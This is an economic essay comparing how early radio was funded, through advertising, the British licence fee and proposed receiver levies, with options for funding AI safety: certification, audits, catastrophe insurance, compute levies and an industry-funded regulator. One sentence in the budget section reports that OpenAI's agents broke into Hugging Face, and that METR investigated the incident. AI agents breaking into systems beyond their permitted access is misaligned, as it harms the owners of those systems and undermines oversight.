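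Historians disagree about whether American radio could have been funded without advertising. Smulyan argues that the outcome was not inevitable. Before the networks, advertising was one of several unsatisfactory options, and it had the loudest opponents and the fewest supporters. The cost of renting wires for the networks changed this. In 1926 NBC appointed Frank Arnold, an advertising executive, to persuade sceptical companies that radio would sell their goods.

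Dempsey thinks the drift towards advertising "may have been inevitable", since a few large companies held most of the important patents and would look for a profit. But Dempsey also believes Hoover's department could have introduced a listener's fee in the early 1920s without much resistance. Several of the surviving letters to Hoover propose such a fee, and none oppose it. However, people who write to officials are not a fair sample of the public, and a fee would have needed an act of Congress.

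Bunk's *Before Net Neutrality, There Was Radio Regulation*, which draws on the historian Robert McChesney's work, emphasises the new Federal Radio Commission's 1928 reallocation of wavelengths, power and hours. The commission favoured commercial stations, on the grounds that they had to provide what the public wanted, and treated non-profit stations as propagandists for their owners' views. The number of non-profit stations fell from more than 200 in 1927 to 65 in 1934.

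Some advertising was probably unavoidable. Stations sold or bartered time before AT&T announced its plan, and WAAM went on doing so when it feared prosecution. The case that advertising had to become almost the only source of money is much weaker, because that outcome depended on the choice of wired networks, Hoover's reluctance and the Commission's allocation of wavelengths.

### What advertisers pay for and what listeners lose

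Anderson and Coate (2005), in *Market Provision of Broadcasting*, worked out when advertising gives people the right amount of programming. They treat a broadcast as a public good used by both listeners and advertisers, where the station can exclude only the advertisers. Each extra advertisement makes the programme a little worse for everyone listening.

A listener's enjoyment of a programme is

β − γa − τλ

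Here β is the value of a programme that suits the listener perfectly, a is the number of advertisements, and γ is the annoyance each one causes. λ measures how far the programme is from the listener's taste, on a scale from 0 to 1. τ is the value the listener loses when the mismatch is greatest.

An advertiser has a new product that a listener will want with probability σ. A listener who wants it will pay up to ω, and the advertiser charges ω, so reaching one listener is worth σω to the advertiser. The listener gains nothing from the purchase to offset the annoyance of the ad. This assumption is unfavorable to advertising, but Anderson and Coate find that their main conclusions hold even if listeners keep some of the gain.

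Let p(a) be the price per listener at which a station can sell a advertisements. It falls as a rises, because the station must attract less eager advertisers. If everyone keeps listening, the three important quantities are:

- Best for society: p(a) = γ
- One station: R′(a) = 0
- Two competing stations: R′(a) = (γ/τ) · R(a)

R(a) is the station's revenue per listener, a · p(a), and R′(a) is what one more advertisement adds to it. The best outcome for society is to admit advertisers until the last one's gain only equals the annoyance its advertisement causes listeners. A station without a competitor sells advertisements until one more would add no revenue, while a station with a competitor stops sooner because some annoyed listeners change stations. The more alike the two programmes are, the smaller τ is and the more listeners leave.

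The $60,000 station from the earlier examples shows what this means in dollars. Suppose that it broadcasts on 300 evenings a year, at $200 each, and that its 100,000 households value an evening at $670 in total, or about $200,000 a year. The keenest advertiser would pay $90 to reach them all, the next $80, the next $70, and so on. The worst mismatch, τ, would come to $240 if every household suffered it. The number of advertisements per evening is then:

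| | Each advertisement annoys the audience by $20 | Each annoys it by $90 |
|---|---|---|
| **Best for society** | 8 | 1 |
| **One station** | 5 | 5 |
| **Each of two competing stations** | 4 | 2 |

The single station sells five advertisements at $50 each, earning $250. To sell a sixth, it would have to lower the price of all six to $40, which would reduce its revenue to $240. It ignores how much advertisements annoy people, because nobody switches off. It therefore broadcasts too few advertisements when they are a minor nuisance and too many when people hate them.

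Hoover and his correspondents worried only about too much advertising. Too little can also be a problem. For example, an advertiser may be willing to pay $40 to tell people about a useful product but be unable to, even though those people would value avoiding the annoyance at only $20.

If one company owned both stations, it wouldn't worry about listeners switching between them and would go back to five advertisements on each. A successful AT&T monopoly might therefore have led to more advertising, although in practice AT&T was stricter about it than its rivals.

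### When advertising pays for too few or too many programmes

Advertisers pay for attention, so they will not necessarily pay more for a programme that listeners value more. If every advertiser in the example would pay only a fifth as much, the station could earn at most $50 an evening. That would not cover the programme's $200 cost, so the station would close and households would lose a programme worth $670 to them. Programmes for poor or scattered audiences are the most likely to disappear this way.

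The market can also supply too many programmes. Suppose a station costs only $100 an evening and each advertisement causes the whole audience $20 worth of annoyance. Two stations would share the households equally and each sell four advertisements at $30, earning $120 each, so both would stay open. The second station gives listeners a programme closer to their taste, but this benefit is worth $60 in total, less than the $100 the station costs to run. The second station is still profitable because it takes most of its revenue from the first.

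Anderson and Coate also asked what would happen if stations could charge listeners. In the example where each advertisement costs the audience $90, the two stations would cut back from two advertisements an evening to one every second evening, and charge a fee. Each station's takings would rise from $80 to $120. Listeners would hear far less advertising, but their combined loss from fees and annoyance would rise from $180 to nearly $238.

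This adds to the argument between Samuelson and Minasian over subscription television. Subscriptions can bring in programmes that advertising would not support, as Minasian hoped, but if the programmes stay the same, broadcasters gain while listeners and advertisers lose. The model leaves out sponsors' influence over programme content.

### What a safety organisation could sell

An AI safety organisation would need to sell something it can withhold from non-payers, and giving away its research would have to help sell it. Radio met the second condition very well, because WEAF's concert gathered an audience that only WEAF could sell to sponsors. A published testing method, by contrast, helps every company that sells tests.

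An organisation could publish a safety test for anyone to use and charge developers to display a certification mark showing that their model had passed. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation that fire insurers helped to start in the 1890s, has long charged manufacturers of electrical goods in this way. Unlike the seal that radio manufacturers proposed in 1922, the mark would give buyers information about the product itself.

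Suppose a certifier spends $3 million developing and publishing a test. Applying it to one model costs $400,000, and a certificate is worth $1 million in extra sales to each of five developers. If all five pay the full $1 million, the certifier has $600,000 left from each after testing, which exactly covers the $3 million.

But a second certifier could use the published test without having paid for it, and sell certificates for $500,000. The first would have to match that price to keep its customers. It would then have only $500,000 left in total and could not recover its costs. It could avoid this by keeping part of the test secret, earning more trust from customers, or getting a regulator to accept only its certificates, but each of these restricts either the test or the competition.

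A regulator could also make certificates compulsory. Developers would then pay for them even if their customers didn't care, but would have a reason to look for the cheapest certificate the regulator accepts.

Customers seem willing to pay for protection against failures that would hurt them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists several companies that already insure businesses against AI failures, including the start-up Armilla and the established insurers Chubb and Munich Re. These policies cover small and medium-sized accidents. A business that uses a chatbot will pay to avoid giving its customers wrong answers, but it has little reason to pay for research on whether a future model might help someone build a weapon.

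### Audits that developers buy

Large developers are about to become regular buyers of audits. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. Its voluntary standards include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The six companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Reuters reported a deadline for hiring the auditors. The Jerusalem Post also ran the Reuters story, under the title *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

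The accord requires each company, by 31 December, to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing the date. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that deadlines for control standards and reviews by company boards follow in January.

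If the companies keep to this, auditors will have paying customers with far more money than the philanthropists and small grant funds that have supported much of the field. Regular contracts would let auditors train and keep staff. They would also learn which faults several companies' models share, although a strict confidentiality clause could stop them from telling anyone else.

Audits are mostly private goods, however, and whether they leave any money for shared work depends partly on how many auditors divide the business. Suppose a new kind of test would cost $2 million to develop, and an auditor has $500,000 left from each contract after paying its staff. An auditor with six contracts has $3 million and can afford the test. If six auditors have one contract each, none can afford it alone. They could agree to share the cost, but each would prefer the others to pay.

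If one auditor did all the work, its mistakes would affect all six companies, and it would have less reason to keep its prices low. But having several auditors does not guarantee rigour, since a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that is too critical.

The accord's signatories could get more shared benefit from the same spending by agreeing to publish their auditors' methods, or by adding a fixed sum for test development to every contract. If each of the six contributed $350,000, they could pay for the $2 million test and have $100,000 left over. Without a penalty for leaving, though, such an agreement would have the same weakness as other voluntary agreements among developers.

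### Insurance that pays for research

An insurer has a more direct reason than an auditor to pay for safety research, because it loses money when accidents happen. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes using this incentive to finance work that individual developers neglect. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI products, though the company did not fund the paper.

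Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs $10 billion, and one insurer covers them all in full. It expects to pay out an average of $500 million a year. A research project costing $60 million would reduce everyone's risk by a fifth, saving the insurer $100 million in the first year, so it should pay for the project. If five separate insurers covered one developer each, the one that paid for the research would save only $20 million that year, and each of the other four would save the same amount without paying anything.

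Two kinds of insurer could combine the savings. A mutual belongs to the companies it insures, so lower losses reduce their premiums. A joint underwriting association is a pool run by several insurance companies. If the law required every frontier developer to buy cover from such a body, it would in effect make the developers or the insurers join a shared research venture, and nobody could save money by staying out.

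The law would have to require developers to buy insurance because they are unlikely to buy enough by choice. A company can't lose more than it owns, so if a disaster costs more than that, other people bear the rest. Trout adds that founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, and that a company racing its competitors worries more about falling behind than about a rare accident.

The proposal depends on several further conditions:

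- The compulsory cover should apply to catastrophes, since customers and ordinary insurance already give developers some reason to prevent small accidents.
- A specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, should cover the few leading developers, so that the savings from research are not split among competitors.
- The law should bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. A developer with a captive would be moving money from one pocket to another.
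- The law should preferably make one party clearly liable for an accident, whether or not it was careless, so that the insurer knows what it is covering.

Insurance can also make people careless because somebody else will pay for the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to limit it by inspecting their clients, charging riskier ones more and making them pay part of any loss. Trout claims only that insurance can reduce harm if these efforts outweigh the carelessness it encourages.

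The nuclear industry is the main precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American plant operators realised that a failure at one plant would damage them all. They set up an institute that inspects plants, does research and spreads good practice. They also formed a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures only members of the institute and now uses the institute's inspections when setting premiums.

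This is encouraging, but it comes from one industry, with a federal regulator that can shut down a plant, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the insurance. Three Mile Island's operators also had liability insurance from a conventional insurer before the accident. Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals are better at solving collective problems, but it is at least as good a sign that insurance alone may not be enough.

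A limit on cover also weakens the insurer's incentive to fund research. If the policies in the example paid at most $1 billion per accident, the insurer's expected payments would fall to $50 million a year and the research would save it only $10 million. It would no longer spend $60 million on the research, although the public would benefit from it as much as before. Raising the limit strengthens the incentive, but it also increases moral hazard and requires a lot of capital. A higher limit would not help with a disaster that left nobody alive to make a claim.

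### Why basic research is the hardest to fund this way

These sales would support some shared AI safety goods much better than others:

| Safety good | What could be sold alongside it | What would probably stay unfunded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for existing models | Certificates and audits | Tests for dangers that don't worry customers or regulators |
| Open-source testing tools | Technical support, or a version that the supplier runs | Features that only universities need |
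| Incident reports | Insurance, since an insurer can require reports from its clients | Reports to people outside the insurance scheme |
| Improvements to known safety methods | Catastrophe insurance | Work whose benefits exceed the policy limits |
| Basic research | Almost nothing at first | Most of it |

Some researchers think today's safety methods will not be enough for much more capable systems, and want to find ways to build AI with mathematical guarantees of safety. Trout accepts that insurers would not pay for such speculative work if it had no bearing on their clients' existing products, and says that public grants remain essential. Insurers are more likely to support research on tests for dangerous capabilities or on controlling AI agents that may not be trustworthy.

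Part of the problem is the delay before research pays off. Suppose that a $60 million project has a one-in-twenty chance of producing, after ten years, a design that makes serious accidents almost impossible. On the earlier figures, such a design would save $500 million a year, so the expected savings are $25 million a year. These would exceed the project's cost within a few years of the result and could continue for decades, but an auditor with a one-year contract would get none of them. A joint underwriting association might even lose business if the project succeeded, because developers with almost no risk would need very little insurance. A mutual has a better incentive, since its members would keep the savings, but a member that expects to be bankrupt or overtaken within ten years would still prefer a lower premium now.

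Selling one thing to pay for another has occasionally supported large-scale basic research. AT&T opened Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1925, the year before it sold its radio stations, and paid for it largely out of the telephone business. Researchers there invented the transistor in 1947, and other companies soon used it too. AT&T could afford long-term research because most American telephone users had no alternative, so a rival could not take its customers by spending less on research. An AI insurer would be similarly free to fund long-term research only if the law kept its customers from leaving.

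## Licence fees on listeners and levies on AI developers

Governments can stop contributors from leaving more directly, by making payment compulsory. Nobody in the 1920s could tell which households were listening to a station, but every listener needed a receiver, which somebody had to make, buy and keep. A licence fee is a compulsory charge on owning or using a receiver, and some or all of the revenue goes to broadcasting. The station still sends an open signal, but the law distinguishes people who have paid from those who haven't.

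This works only if evading the fee is a bad bet:

chance of getting caught × fine > fee

In the earlier example, each of 100,000 households owes 60 cents a year towards a $60,000 station. If inspectors catch one evader in ten and the fine is $10, evasion costs an average of $1 a year, so paying is cheaper. If they catch only one in twenty, evasion costs 50 cents, and a household that cares only about money will evade.

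Like a subscription, the licence fee excludes people who value the programmes at less than the fee. But a household that has paid can listen to other stations, or for longer, at no extra charge.

### The meeting of May 1922

Britain already had the legal power to charge listeners. Since 1904 anyone who wanted to receive wireless signals had needed a licence from the Post Office, which had issued about 2,000 by 1913. American law required licences only for transmitters.

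On 18 May 1922 the Post Office called the radio manufacturers to a private meeting in London. For almost a century historians thought no full account of it survived. Prosser (2018), in *Marconi Proposes*, used a transcript from the Royal Mail archives to show that the manufacturers, rather than the officials, proposed both creating a single broadcaster and funding it with licence money.

Twenty companies said they wanted to broadcast, and the Post Office was ready to license several of them. Godfrey Isaacs, managing director of the Marconi company, then raised the problem Kaempffert was describing in America. Each station would cost at least £50 a day to run. The set makers could afford that while sets were selling well, but "there must come a time sooner or later when the demand is satiated". Isaacs suggested they all join a single company to run the stations.

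Hugo Hirst, the chairman of Britain's General Electric Company, suggested that the Post Office might spend part of its ten-shilling licence fee on programmes, though he called this "only an idea". A reader of The Times had proposed something similar in April, but Hirst's version reached the people who could act on it. The Post Office had already ruled out advertising, so it had few other sources of funding to offer. Prosser argues that officials had exaggerated the problems of American radio to justify that ban. They often repeated Hoover's warning of "frantic chaos", but it was about millions of people using radio as a telephone.

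The plan was for stations in eight cities. At £50 a day each, they would cost £146,000 a year. If the broadcaster received five shillings from each licence, it would need 584,000 licence holders to cover that, nearly 300 times the number in 1913.

### Ten shillings a year and a tenth of the price

The manufacturers therefore wanted a second source of money. Briggs describes the bargaining that summer in *The Birth of Broadcasting*. One official had first thought of giving the broadcaster a quarter of the licence fee. The Post Office then offered half. The manufacturers asked for a 15-shilling fee and wanted to keep ten shillings of it, warning that the programmes would otherwise suffer. The government refused to set the fee above ten shillings.

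The company also charged its members a royalty of 10% of the wholesale price of their sets. A £10 set brought in £1, as much as four years of the company's share of one licence. But the maker paid the royalty only once per set, and the manufacturers expected this income to dwindle after the boom. They planned to spend it on building stations and on a reserve fund, and to pay the running costs from licences. This division was sensible because the building work, like the royalty income, would be temporary, while the running costs and licence income would continue.

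The American manufacturers' levy could not stop a maker from refusing to pay and selling cheaper sets. *Broadcasting of concerts etc by Wireless Telegraphy*, an official letter of the time, describes the same worry in Britain. The solution was to tie the listener's licence fee to the manufacturer's royalty. An ordinary listener's licence covered only sets with the BBC's mark, and only companies that paid the royalty could use the mark. For two years those companies could sell only British-made sets.

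The manufacturers accepted a 7.5% limit on the broadcasting company's dividends in return for a home market without foreign competition. Listeners paid for some of this through the price of their sets. It also helped that Isaacs would license Marconi's patents only to a single scheme. Even so, the companies nearly formed two rival broadcasters before they agreed on one.

### The listeners who built their own sets

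The Post Office also issued licences to experimenters, who could build their own sets. The Postmaster General told Parliament in April 1923 that both kinds of licence cost ten shillings, but that the experimental one did not require a set with the BBC's mark (Hansard, 1923). Experimenters therefore paid the licence fee but did not pay the royalty.

The difference in price could be large. Marconi charged manufacturers 12s 6d for each valve-holder, on top of the BBC's royalty. On a two-valve set with a wholesale price of £10, the two charges came to £2 5s, more than four years of licence fees.

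Far more people applied for experimenters' licences than the Post Office had expected, and it delayed many of the applications because it doubted that all the applicants were doing experiments. Some people listened without a licence and avoided both charges. A speaker quoted in Radio Broadcast recalled the rule that everyone who "made, bought, borrowed, stole, or otherwise got a receiver" owed the fee, and joked that everyone obeyed it.

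A government committee under Sir Frederick Sykes, a member of Parliament, recommended one ten-shilling licence for everybody and an end to the royalty. The change came in stages. In October 1923, according to an article in Radio Broadcast (1925), an "interim license" let owners of unlicensed sets become legal for 15 shillings. The company received 12s 6d of this, two and a half times its share of an ordinary licence, which partly made up for the royalty it had lost. The Post Office cut the fee in July 1924, and from January 1925 a single ten-shilling licence covered any set from any country. Radio Broadcast credits the cut with helping the number of licences grow.

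Australia's sealed sets had made legal listening worse than illegal listening. Britain at first made a milder version of the same mistake, but corrected it within about two years by making legal listening cheap and easy to understand.

The Orkney News' *Free broadcasting 100 years ago* (2025) quotes a parliamentary report that put the number of licences at 200,000 at the end of 1923 and 2.5 million in 1928. The second figure brought in £1.25 million a year. The Post Office kept 12.5% for its costs, and the Treasury took a share of the remainder that rose with the number of licences:

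| Licences | Treasury's share of what remained | BBC's share of the whole fee |
|---|---|---|
| First million | 10% | 78.75% |
| Second million | 20% | 70% |
| Beyond two million | 30% | 61.25% |

The BBC received about £897,000, or 71.75% of the total. That was six times the cost of the eight stations Isaacs had in mind, so the fee had clearly solved the funding problem. The revenue is weaker evidence that compulsion made radio popular, because American audiences also grew quickly without a fee.

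A second committee, under the Earl of Crawford, recommended in 1926 that a public corporation take over from the manufacturers' company. The Postmaster General praised the old system but said that it "was not designed to meet the requirements of its maturity" (Hansard). By then the manufacturers had sold many radios, and listeners were paying for the programmes.

### Kellogg's stamp on valves and crystals

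An American plan of the same period would have charged a fee on the receiver parts that wore out. H. D. Kellogg Jr. of Haverford, Pennsylvania, entered it in *Radio Broadcast*'s 1924 contest, *Who Is to Pay for Broadcasting and How?*, which drew more than 800 entries. It won the $500 prize in March 1925.

Kellogg wanted manufacturers to put a government stamp on every valve and crystal they sold. The price of the stamp would depend on how long the part usually lasted, so that each valve contributed $2 a year and each crystal 50 cents. A valve that lasted two years would carry a $4 stamp. Kellogg's estimate of the income was:

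| | Sets in use | Yearly charge per set | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve sets, with two valves each | 4 million | $4 | $16 million |
| Crystal sets | 6 million | $0.50 | $3 million |
| Cost of collection | | | −$1 million |
| **Left for programmes** | | | **$18 million** |

This would have given each of 25 powerful stations $720,000 a year, twelve times the cost of the station in the earlier example. By comparison, a British licence cost about $2.35 at the exchange rate in WordDisk's *BBC receiver license 1923*.

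Valves were a clever choice because a few companies controlled the patents and made nearly all of them, so the government could collect from a handful of factories instead of millions of homes. Amateurs could wind their own coils but could hardly make a good valve. Owners of expensive sets would pay more, as would people who listened a lot and wore out their valves. That seemed fair to Kellogg, although it meant charging people for extra hours of listening that cost the station nothing. Crystals were harder to tax because many more suppliers sold them.

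Kellogg's figure of ten million sets was much too high. About 2.75 million American households had a radio in 1925, according to later US government statistics. With the same mix of sets, the stamps would have raised about $5.2 million, close to Hoover's estimate of what American broadcasting already cost.

Nobody in government seriously considered the plan. The magazine's own editors thought it too simple and objected to a federal bureau of broadcasting, which they expected the public to resist. Kellogg had made this worse by recommending government control of the stations as a way to "crystallize and direct public opinion". Sponsors were also beginning to pay for programmes without any new law. The collection method was probably the best part of the plan, but Kellogg had attached it to a national broadcaster that few Americans wanted.

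### The licence fee a century later

The British fee stayed at ten shillings until 1946, while the number of licences rose to more than 10 million, so the BBC's income could grow for more than twenty years without anyone agreeing to a higher rate. Once nearly every home had a licence, only a higher rate could increase its income. The government, which sets the rate, kept it at £159 from April 2021 to April 2024, while prices rose by roughly a fifth.

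The fee now applies to watching live television or the BBC's online service, and is £180 a year. Britain had about 23.3 million licences in 2026, roughly 3 million fewer than in 2018. At the current rate, those 3 million licences would bring in about £540 million a year.

Some of the loss comes from evasion. The BBC estimated that about 12.5% of the households that needed a licence in 2024–25 did not have one. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that inspectors made 50% more visits to unlicensed homes that year without selling more licences. Other households have lawfully stopped paying because they watch only services such as Netflix. Stricter inspection can't recover that money, since these households no longer do what the fee is charged on.

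Germany faced the same problem and changed the basis of its charge. Since 2013 every household has owed a contribution whether or not it has a television or radio, and the rate is now €18.36 a month. Revenue rose so much that the states cut the rate slightly in 2015. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the charge in 2018, except on second homes. People who never use the service object to paying, but they would pay no more if they did use it, so the charge doesn't discourage anyone from watching.

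In Germany, an independent commission works out how much the broadcasters need, but all sixteen states must approve any increase in the broadcasting fee. In 2020 the state of Saxony-Anhalt blocked a rise of 86 cents a month, and the Constitutional Court put it into effect the next year.

Compulsory fees can also fail badly when they are hard to enforce. About 65% of Polish households evaded the licence fee in 2012, since people had to register themselves and inspectors could not enter their homes without permission. Italy made its fee much harder to avoid in 2016 by adding it to electricity bills.

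The BBC's charter expires at the end of 2027, and the British government opened a review of it in December 2025. In its consultation, the government asked about reforming the licence fee and about advertising and subscriptions.

All these schemes had to settle what to charge for, who could avoid it, how the income would keep up with costs, and who would collect it:

| | What people pay for | Easiest way to avoid it | What changes the income | Who collects |
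|---|---|---|---|---|
| **British royalty** | A new set | Build one at home | Sales of new sets | The BBC, from manufacturers |
| **British licence fee** | Using a receiver | Don't register, or watch only streaming services | The number of users, and a rate set by government | At first the Post Office, now the BBC |
| **Kellogg's stamp** | A valve or crystal | Find an unstamped crystal | Sales of replacement parts | The federal government, from manufacturers |
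| **German contribution** | Having a home | Qualify for an exemption | The number of homes, and a rate that the states approve | The broadcasters' joint office |

### A pooled fund for testing AI

A levy is a compulsory charge on a defined group of firms or users, with the money set aside for a stated purpose. A levy on AI developers is much easier to collect than one on the public, because there are so few developers.

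In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed that the leading companies pay into a common fund. Each might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, mainly data centres and their equipment. By the paper's figures, that would be about $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them.

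Even the smallest of these contributions would matter in such a small field. The Decoder reported that AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits of frontier AI, had raised $7.5 million in total.

Under the percentage, a company that doubles its spending also doubles its payment, whereas the AI Safety Fund left open how payments should scale. But the plan relies on companies agreeing to pay, so it is not yet a levy. A company that left would lose the credibility of an independent assessment, but it might not care if its customers never asked for one. It would still benefit from any testing methods that the fund published. The proposal could work as the first stage of a compulsory scheme, just as the manufacturers' talks of 1922 prepared the way for the British one.

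### A regulator that the industry pays for

In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a frontier AI regulatory organisation, a private body that would write and enforce safety rules under the supervision of a federal agency. The best-known model for such a body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers and charges them fees based partly on their revenue.

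A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. This would mean a model whose training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, until experts could devise a test based on what a model can do. Independent auditors would check each member every year. Google says the industry would fund the body, but gives no formula for dividing the cost. It also wants audit reports to stay confidential between the company and the regulator, so other developers would learn from them only if the regulator turned the findings into general standards.

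In July, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis published his own version and said he wanted the body to start work before the end of the year. Thomas (2026) reports in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan.

Thomas, who had suggested a FINRA for AI in April, also explains how to pay for it. Compute providers, the companies that rent out the computers on which AI runs, would pay a levy and pass it on to their customers. A law would set upper and lower limits on the levy as a percentage of spending on compute. Within those limits, the regulator would propose its own budget and the supervising agency would approve it.

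This arrangement is better than the British or German one for raising the rate, because a sudden increase in the need for testing would not require a new vote in a legislature. The upper limit protects the companies from a regulator that grows without restraint, and the lower limit prevents them from underfunding it. But Congress would have to pass a law to create the arrangement, and the companies would have strong reasons to lobby over both limits.

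### What a levy could be based on

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on automation, and five general reforms. Few of them are meant to pay for safety work. Ramzanali's aims include making companies pay their share of public costs, discouraging layoffs and limiting the power of large firms. A policy brief from ITEP, an American tax research group, emphasises fairness, specific harms and a public stake in AI companies. One paper described on TaxProf Blog, though, mentions using the money to fund regulators. According to the Tax Foundation, Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" paid for by the industry, without settling which tax would supply it.

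Profit is currently a poor base for a safety levy because it would exempt some of the developers whose models most need testing. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax.

A fixed charge on tokens, the small units of text in which companies sell AI services, can exceed the price of the tokens if that price falls fast enough. The AI Daily Brief says that token prices have fallen about 200-fold a year for two years. Suppose a million tokens cost $10 and the charge on them is 10 cents, or 1%. After one more such fall, they would cost 5 cents, and the charge would be twice the price. A charge set as a percentage of revenue avoids this. Representative Greg Casar's token-tax bill uses both tokens and revenue. In a New York Times interview reproduced on TaxProf Blog, he said this would stop companies from gaming the system.

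Brookings' *The future of tax policy* recommends that token taxes apply only to final consumers, because a tax on sales between businesses builds up at each stage of production. That is good advice for a large tax meant to raise general revenue. For a levy of a few hundredths of a per cent, the build-up would be too small to matter, and exempting sales to businesses would remove much of the tax base.

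A tax on AI chips would be the closest counterpart to Kellogg's stamp. Nvidia sells most of these chips, as a few companies once sold most valves, and a developer cannot make its own in a workshop. Google and Amazon design their own chips, so the tax would have to cover those as well. It would also share the British royalty's weakness of raising most of its money during a sales boom and little afterwards, even though the chips remain in use.

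### What a levy would cost

Suppose an American regulator has the following yearly budget:

- $200 million for 200 specialists, at the $1 million each that Thomas gives as a benchmark.
- $40 million for 100 large investigations.
- $60 million for research and tests that anyone can use.

The evaluator METR recently used $400,000 worth of tokens to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI paid for the tokens.

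The budget comes to $300 million. In early 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft told investors to expect about $650 billion of capital spending between them that year, most of it connected with AI. If some of that base escapes the levy, the rate on the rest must rise:

rate = budget / (base × (1 − share that escapes))

| Share of the base that escapes | Rate on the rest | Bill for a company that spends $100 billion |
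|---|---|---|
| None | 0.046% | $46 million |
| A quarter | 0.062% | $62 million |
| Half | 0.092% | $92 million |
| Nine-tenths | 0.46% | $460 million |

With full coverage, the rate is almost exactly the one that Koivula and Tlaie suggested. Even if nine-tenths of the base escaped the levy, the rate would be below 0.5%. In the earlier example, the radio manufacturers' levy would have taken more than half of a maker's profit on each set. AI developers could easily afford this levy, though they may have other reasons to resist one, such as a fear that the regulator will delay their models.

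A levy on capital spending would fall mostly on the companies that own data centres, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computers. A developer that rents could build the most dangerous model in the country and owe very little. Thomas proposes charging for the use of compute, which would reach the developer through its rent.

The second drawback is that construction booms end. If capital spending fell by half, the levy would raise $150 million, but the models already running would need as much testing as before. The British manufacturers' answer in 1922 was that money from a boom can pay for buildings, equipment and a reserve, while a steadier charge can pay the staff. For AI, the steadier charge could be on compute use or revenue.

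Whoever collects the money may also want to keep some of it. By 1928 the British government was keeping more than a quarter of the licence fee, a share that included the Post Office's costs. A levy that goes directly to the regulator, with published accounts, would be harder to divert than a tax that goes to the Treasury first.

### Foreign developers and open-weight models

A foreign developer that pays no levy could offer slightly lower prices to American customers. A levy would also be hard to collect on open-weight models because there may be no seller to charge. Someone who runs one on their own computer is in much the same position as the British listener with a home-made set.

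How far a levy reaches depends on its base:

| | Capital spending | Rented compute | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **American developer that rents its computers** | No, but its landlord pays | Yes | Yes, through its landlord |
| **Foreign model in an American data centre** | No, but the data centre's owner pays | Yes | Yes, through the owner |
| **Foreign model that Americans use over the internet** | No | No | Only if its chips come from a seller that pays |
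| **Open-weight model on a company's own machines** | Only if the company itself is covered | No | Yes, when the company buys the chips |

Thomas chose compute providers partly because the charge would then cover foreign and open-weight models run on American computers. Companies that own their data centres, such as Google, would have to pay on the compute they supply to themselves, or the levy would favour them over competitors that rent.

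Critics of token taxes warn that customers would move to foreign providers, but that risk depends on the rate. Suppose a business spends $1 million a year on AI and half of that pays for compute. A levy of 0.046% on compute would add about $230 to its bill, which is too little to justify changing supplier. A 10% tax on the whole bill would add $100,000, which might be enough to make the business switch. Adding a small safety levy to a large general tax on AI would therefore put the levy's revenue at risk, because customers who left to avoid the tax would stop paying the levy too.

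So these gaps would reduce the levy's income only slightly. They matter more for the safety rules that come with it, because a model on which no levy is paid may also escape testing. Thomas proposes that the supervising agency test open-weight models at public expense and keep a register of those that companies may use. But a register can't prevent somebody from downloading an unapproved model and running it at home.

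### Small developers

A flat membership fee would be hard on small firms. A $10 million fee would equal 0.05% of annual compute spending for a company that spends $20 billion a year on compute, but 5% for a start-up that spends $200 million. With a levy of 0.046% of compute spending, the start-up would pay $92,000.

Thomas wants start-ups that build frontier models to be members, so that they have a say in the rules, and argues that the cost would be small beside their spending on compute. The arithmetic supports this for the levy. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At $2 an hour, the run would cost about $140 million and the levy would be about $64,000.

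Complying with the rules may cost small firms much more than the levy, because auditing a small company's model can take as long as auditing a large company's. The regulator could pay for members' first audits out of the levy, which would move some of the cost to the largest spenders.

A membership threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. If a developer owes nothing for training a model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations but millions in fees and audits for one trained with 10²⁶, some will stop at the lower figure or falsely report that they did. A percentage charge on all compute spending would rise gradually. The regulator could exempt the first few million dollars of spending, so that a university or a small business would owe nothing.

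### Fees that developers can decline

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to developers and collect fees to pay for the work. Joining would be voluntary, which makes the plan easier to pass than a compulsory levy but brings back the free-rider problem that a levy is meant to solve.

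Suppose the clearinghouse costs $50 million a year and five developers value membership at $20 million, $15 million, $11 million, $8 million and $3 million. The total is $57 million, so the clearinghouse is worth having. If all five join and share the cost equally, each pays $10 million. The last two would lose money and stay out, which raises the fee for each of the other three to $16.7 million. At that price the second and third developers leave too, and the first will not pay $50 million alone.

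Charging each developer according to its size might save the scheme if the large ones also gain the most. But it would not attract developers that expect their models to do badly in an audit, and the public would gain the most from auditing those developers.

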